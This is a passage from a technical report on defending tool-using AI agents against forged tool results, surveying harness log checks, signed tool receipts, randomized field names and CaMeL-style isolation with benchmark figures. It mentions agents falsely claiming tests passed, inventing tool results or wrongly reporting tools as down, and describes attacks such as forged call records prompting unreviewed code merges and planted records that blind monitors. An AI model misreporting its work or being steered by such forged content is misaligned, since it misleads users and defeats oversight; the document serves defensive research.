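A developer could train the agent to test a tool that is reported as broken, when a test is safe. The method in *IH-Challenge* would need a different checking program that checks the harness's log to see whether the agent tried the tool. The training would also have to include real outages. Otherwise the agent could score well by ignoring every failure report, much as a model trained only on forbidden requests could score well by refusing everything. Neither Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues trained a model this way.

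## Checks outside the model on what tools did

A forged tool result can change what the model infers about past calls, but it can't add an entry to the harness's log. The harness can therefore refuse an action when the log lacks a required earlier call. Such checks are useful to teams that rent a model through an online service because, as *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) observes, these teams can restrict the model's actions but can't change its beliefs.

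### Requiring a real call before a merge

In the pull-request attack, the agent merged code that it had never fetched. A harness could prevent this with one rule:

allow merge(p, v) only if the log contains a successful fetch_code(p, v),

where p is the number of the pull request and v identifies the exact version of its code. The attack would then go differently:

1. The agent fetches the description, which contains the forged record of the code call. The log has no entry for the code.
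2. The agent concludes that the code is safe and requests the merge.
3. The harness finds no fetch of this code in its log, refuses the merge, and tells the agent which call is missing.
4. The agent fetches the code, and the attacker's script enters the model's context for the first time.
5. The agent reviews the real code. The rule now permits a merge, so the outcome depends on the review.

The rule includes v because a contributor could add new code after the agent has read the old version. The harness also has to recognise merges, which is hard if the agent merges by running a shell command, since the same command can be written in many ways. Providing a separate merge tool and blocking merges through the shell would be safer.

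*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of tool calls. One rule lets a shop's agent look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Agent-C checks each proposed call against a record of real inputs and outputs, and makes the model try again if the call breaks a rule. On simulated retail and airline tasks, conformance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, although this measure counts only tasks completed without breaking a rule.

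In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that their software applies the rules exactly as written. They tested five Qwen models on similar customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden data-changing calls without the software and none with it. Task success was 72.7% without the software. With it, task success was 70.9% when each refusal came with an explanation, which is not a statistically significant drop, and 68.9% when refusals came without one.

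The perfect scores in both studies are unsurprising, because the same rules determined which calls to block and which to count as violations. Agents' responses to a refusal are less predictable. Sankar and colleagues found that agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 9.1% of cases when the refusal included an explanation and 5.5% when it didn't. The agent should never have taken many of the other refused actions, but the low rate suggests that a small model might not get from step 3 to step 4. The pull request would then stay unmerged, which is much better than merging the attacker's script.

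### Evidence that an attacker can't write

The reliability of a log check depends on which entries it accepts as evidence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a check can go wrong, using recorded AgentDojo runs replayed through monitoring software. One rule flagged any payment to someone who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, and a similar rule covered emails to unknown recipients.

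A simple version of the software accepted any name that had appeared earlier in the run in text formatted like a data record. When the researchers planted one line in that format with the attacker's name, the software stopped flagging 94.0% of the 403 banking runs and 99.0% of the 203 email runs it had flagged before. It used no language model to reach these verdicts, so ordinary software can also treat planted text as a real record.

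A stricter version accepted a name only if it came from the answer to a lookup that the agent had actually issued. The planted line then had no effect on any run. Without the planted line, the two versions flagged the same runs, so a test with no attacker wouldn't have shown that one of them was unsafe. Kekatos and colleagues note that even the strict version fails if an attacker can forge a matching lookup or take over the tool that answers it. The harness therefore has to create its log entries when it runs a call, rather than reconstruct them later from the context.

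### What a log check misses

A real call can return false content. If the code tool were malicious, the log would still contain the required fetch and the rule would permit the merge. The rule would also permit the merge if a comment carried a forged maintainer's name, because the comment reaches the agent inside a genuine tool result. To catch these cases, the harness would need a second source, such as its own copy of the code from the hosting service or the author field reported by the service's software.

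The check also depends on someone knowing in advance which calls an action requires. This is easy for a merge, but an agent asked why a website is slow might check error logs, a database or a recent code change, depending on what it finds, so nobody can list the necessary calls before the work starts.

Rules that cover every task tend to be imprecise. Kekatos and colleagues tried five such rules, including one that requires earlier approval for any irreversible action. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. AgentDojo's users speak only once, at the start, and never approve anything, so the rules flagged every risky type of action. Compared with flagging every payment, the more specific rule about unknown payees cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2%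 to 70.0%.

Specific rules take work to write and can be wrong. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools. They drafted the rules with a language model and corrected them by hand, and their proofs can't show that a rule is missing. Even in a benchmark built from templates, Gurram found that the stored list of required calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

An operator could instead block everything that lacks explicit permission. Sankar and colleagues tried this on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, by letting agents read data but not change it. The attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks in the user's own messages and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many required changing data. Completion stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.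 It seems more practical to write careful rules for a few actions with serious consequences, such as merging code or paying refunds, and accept that other skipped calls will go unnoticed.

Rules about actions don't apply when the agent only tells the user that the tests passed. If that claim is false, software can catch it only by comparing the agent's answer with what the tools did.

### Signed records of tool calls

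Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposed that the harness issue a receipt for every tool call, signed with a secret key. The receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, digital fingerprints of the input and output, the number of results and a few important facts. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key, so it can't create a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

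Software compares the claims in the agent's answer with the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the software flags the answer. It also flags any claim that cites a nonexistent receipt.

Basu tested this on 1,800 prepared answers in four languages, after inserting an error into two-thirds of them. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never ran, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. Looking up a missing receipt should always give the right result, so it is unclear why the system missed 5.8% of the invented calls. The errors were also synthetic, and no attacker was trying to avoid detection.

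Gurram cites these receipts as the closest earlier work on fabricated tool results but doesn't test them. The study instead tested a simpler monitor without signatures, which withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. This monitor can't detect a result that the agent invented without calling a tool, because there is no tool output to compare with the answer. It was also worse than random selection at choosing which answers to withhold. On 186 tasks where it stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering, the same model without the monitor had been wrong on 100. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones.

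A receipt check should detect an invented call more easily, because the missing receipt is the evidence. But the software first has to recognise when the model is claiming a tool result. Basu's system relies partly on the model to label its own claims, and 8% to 15% of answers lacked the labels, depending on the model. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, used a small classifier to find claims of completed actions in ordinary prose, then matched them with signed records of MCP calls. In 60 live runs, this caught 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate ones.

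Signatures are useful when a record has to pass through the model or another company's system, but they add little if the same trusted program writes and reads the log. In the airline example, the flight server accepted an invented transaction identifier because it couldn't look up payments. If the payment server had signed its confirmation, the flight server could have rejected the forgery without looking anything up.

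That signature would have to cover the particular booking as well as the amount. Otherwise, a customer might use one genuine payment to obtain several tickets. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that someone can attach a valid record to the wrong claim, action or run. Sankar and colleagues prevent a similar problem with customer confirmations by tying each one to an exact action and accepting it only once.

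A signature also doesn't show that a tool's report is true. If an MCP server reports success when it has done nothing, Maxwell's software accurately records and signs that false report.

### Random names and stripped characters

Receipts don't stop the model from mistaking a forged record inside a real result for a genuine one. Choi and colleagues tested two ways to make records harder to forge.

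The harness adds six random characters to every field name in a tool's output, so "name" might become "name_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right ending. An attacker who writes an email in advance doesn't know the ending, so the fields they forge don't match the real ones. On web pages, the harness gives each button a random label instead of a number. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, already did this, and the attack that made other agents click "Buy Now" failed against it.

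**Stripped characters.** The harness removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from text that outsiders can write. It has to remove many kinds of characters, because models also treat inexact imitations of delimiters as real.

The table shows the lowest and highest results across the six models.

| Defence | Attack success on JSON | Correct answers on JSON, no attack | Attack success on web pages | Correct answers on web pages, no attack |
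| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.3–43.3% | 81.2–84.8% | 33.3–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker doesn't guess | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 0% | 97.8–100% |
| Random names, attacker guesses correctly | 0–3.0% | 74.1–83.9% | 60.0–100% | 97.8–100% |
| Stripped characters | 0–3.0% | 67.9–72.3% | 0–26.7% | 67.2–80.6% |

Stripping characters made the models much worse at ordinary tasks, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters as the attacks and the models could no longer read them properly. Random names had little effect on most models, although Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on JSON fell from 81.2% to 74.1%.

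On web pages, a correct guess defeated the random labels completely. Claude Opus 4.5 fell for 73.3% of these attacks, compared with 33.3% when the page had ordinary numbers, perhaps because a correct random label makes a forged button look more authentic. A lucky guess is unlikely. Six characters drawn from lowercase letters and digits allow

36⁶ ≈ 2.2 billion

combinations. A leak is a more realistic danger, so the harness should choose new labels for each run and keep them out of anything the attacker can read.

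With JSON, a correct guess hardly helped the attacker. The extra instruction about which fields to trust may have made the models more careful about structure in general, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the names.

Random names can only be given to fields or labels, so they can't protect free text such as a document. They also don't directly address a forged tool call, which imitates the boundary between calls. A harness could put a random code on every genuine call and result, but this experiment didn't test that.

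### Limiting what untrusted text can affect

Several defences accept that the model may misread a forged record and try to limit the consequences.

In IsolateGPT, one part of the system makes a plan from the user's request before reading any outside material, and other parts carry it out. An attacker's email then can't add a new task, but it can still supply a false name or price to a planned step.

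A fixed plan should be more useful against skipped calls. If the plan for a pull request includes fetching the code, and the harness runs every step, a forged record in the pull request's description can't remove that step. However, *SPA* (2026) notes that the planner usually reads tool names and descriptions before any tool has run, so a description that falsely calls a rival tool deprecated can influence the plan itself.

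**Permission policies.** *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model turns the user's request into a list of permitted tool calls, with limits on their arguments. The model proposes changes to the list as the agent learns more, and ordinary software checks whether each change would permit anything new. If it would, the change needs approval, as only 6% of updates did in the paper's AgentDojo tests. Changes that only narrow the list take effect automatically. Progent cut the success rate of AgentDojo's planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0%.

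False data is harder for this system to handle because a forbidden action can look the same as a permitted one. When a user asks for a merge, the policy has to permit it, whether or not the agent has read the code. Automatically narrowing the policy could even help an attacker. In an example by Shi and colleagues, the agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy then permits messages only to that name. If an attacker forged the name in the result, the policy might permit messages only to the attacker, without anyone having to approve the change.

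*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system that builds on an idea of Willison's and uses separate models to plan the task and to read untrusted text. The first model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the task. The second, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The program stores this information as variables, so instructions in an email never reach the planning model. The second model can still misread a forged record and extract the attacker's value.

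**Tracking where data came from.** CaMeL also labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels before every tool call. A policy might forbid a payment to an account number that came from the body of an email. Choi and colleagues tested three versions:

- No Policy separates the two models but doesn't enforce rules about the labels.
- Normal enforces rules about values that pass from one step to the next.
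- Strict also considers whether untrusted data influenced the decision to act. If a program merges a pull request only when a review finds it safe, no text from the contributor has to enter the merge command, but that text still helped to determine whether the merge happened.

The Strict version shows how good protection can interfere with useful work. A code review should depend on the contributor's code, which is untrusted. A system that blocks every action influenced by untrusted data would therefore also block legitimate merges, unless someone writes a rule that permits them.

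### Protection and lost utility

Choi and colleagues tested these defences against their 108 data injections, using an agent built on GPT-5.2. The table includes the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, where they report it.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 108 | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53 | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| IsolateGPT | 44 | 40.7% | – |
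| Random names | 31 | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL, No Policy | 27 | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, Normal | 25 | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | 24 | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, Strict | 0 | 0% | 36.5% |

Only CaMeL Strict stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Some of that loss may come from extra rules the researchers added to cover data that reaches the agent's final answer.

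Random names and Progent each blocked around half of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent, and each reduced the task completion rate by about three to five percentage points. Their results differ by only seven attacks, and two versions of CaMeL fall between them, so this test doesn't establish which of the four defenses is best. Random names are simpler to add because they don't need a second language model to write policies.

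The result for CaMeL Normal probably understates what its design can do. Choi and colleagues found that the software lost track of a value's source when the second model extracted the value from a tool's output, so untrusted values passed the checks as trusted. This bug would explain why CaMeL Normal, which adds rules, stopped only two more attacks than the No Policy version. They reported it to CaMeL's developers.

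The attacks that got past random names all added an extra item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a fake transaction in a bank history. The agent didn't need to look for a particular field name to add up all the transactions, so it included the fake one even though its field names had the wrong ending. Ordinary software could prevent this error by computing the total from the tool's original output, because a parser wouldn't count text inside a description as another transaction.

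Operators can also use different protection for different actions. An agent could rely on random names when it summarises email, but it would need strict source tracking or a person's approval before it sends money. Approval helps only if the person sees information from the harness's log, and the prompts in the pull-request attack did not include any.

### Checking whether a tool is available

To catch a false claim that a tool is unavailable, the harness has to check whether the tool is available. A log can show that the agent never called the search tool, but skipping it would be reasonable if the tool really were broken.

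A fresh copy of the server's tool list can disprove a claim that the tool no longer exists, but not a claim that the service behind it is down. For that, the harness can require a real attempt:

allow the agent to replace tool X or report it as broken only if the log contains a recent failed call to X.

In the ToolCommander example, this rule would have made the agent try the three YouTube tools it had ignored. The operator would need to specify which tools can replace one another and how recent a failure must be to count. Kekatos and colleagues showed that monitoring software can apply such time limits. In logs they wrote themselves, the software permitted an export 12 hours after the user had consented but not 48 hours after. For an outage, a few minutes might be a better limit.

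Some calls, such as payments, aren't safe to repeat blindly. Maxwell's software helps with this by recording four outcomes separately:

| What the record shows | What it means for another attempt |
| --- | --- |
| The server rejected the call before running it | The harness can correct the call and try again |
| The tool ran and reported an error | Another attempt is safe only if the first one changed nothing |
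| The server crashed during the call | The action may have happened, so the harness should look up the result first |
| The tool completed the call | The tool was working, at least at that moment |

The software sorted all 40 calls correctly in a test with deliberate faults. If a server returns a non-standard error code, the software treats the tool as having run, which is safer for payments. Sankar and colleagues take a similar precaution: their system records each call before running it and doesn't automatically repeat a call whose outcome is unknown.

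The user should also receive an accurate account of what went wrong. The harness can write part of it from its log, for example that the search tool timed out twice or that the agent never called it. A user who reads that the agent never called the tool has reason to doubt that it was down.

Checking the agent's own wording automatically is harder. Seven of the 13 false alarms in Maxwell's live test came from honest reports of failed attempts, which the software misread as claims of success. An agent that has to rewrite such a sentence until it passes might leave out the failure, so a harness should take the status of a call directly from its log.

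Calling the tool also can't settle every claim about it. If a tool returns a message that it has been retired and replaced by another, the log will contain a real call with that result, and a second call will probably return the same message. The harness can then check who published the replacement. A replacement from the same publisher may be routine, but the publisher may also be the attacker, as in the replacement-notice test. An operator who needs to rely on the tool would have to review the replacement before the agent uses it.

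The success rates for log checks, receipts and CaMeL come from tests involving broken rules, invented results, planted instructions and forged data. They don't measure how often requiring the agent to try a tool would defeat a false outage report, or how many useless calls that requirement would add during a real outage.
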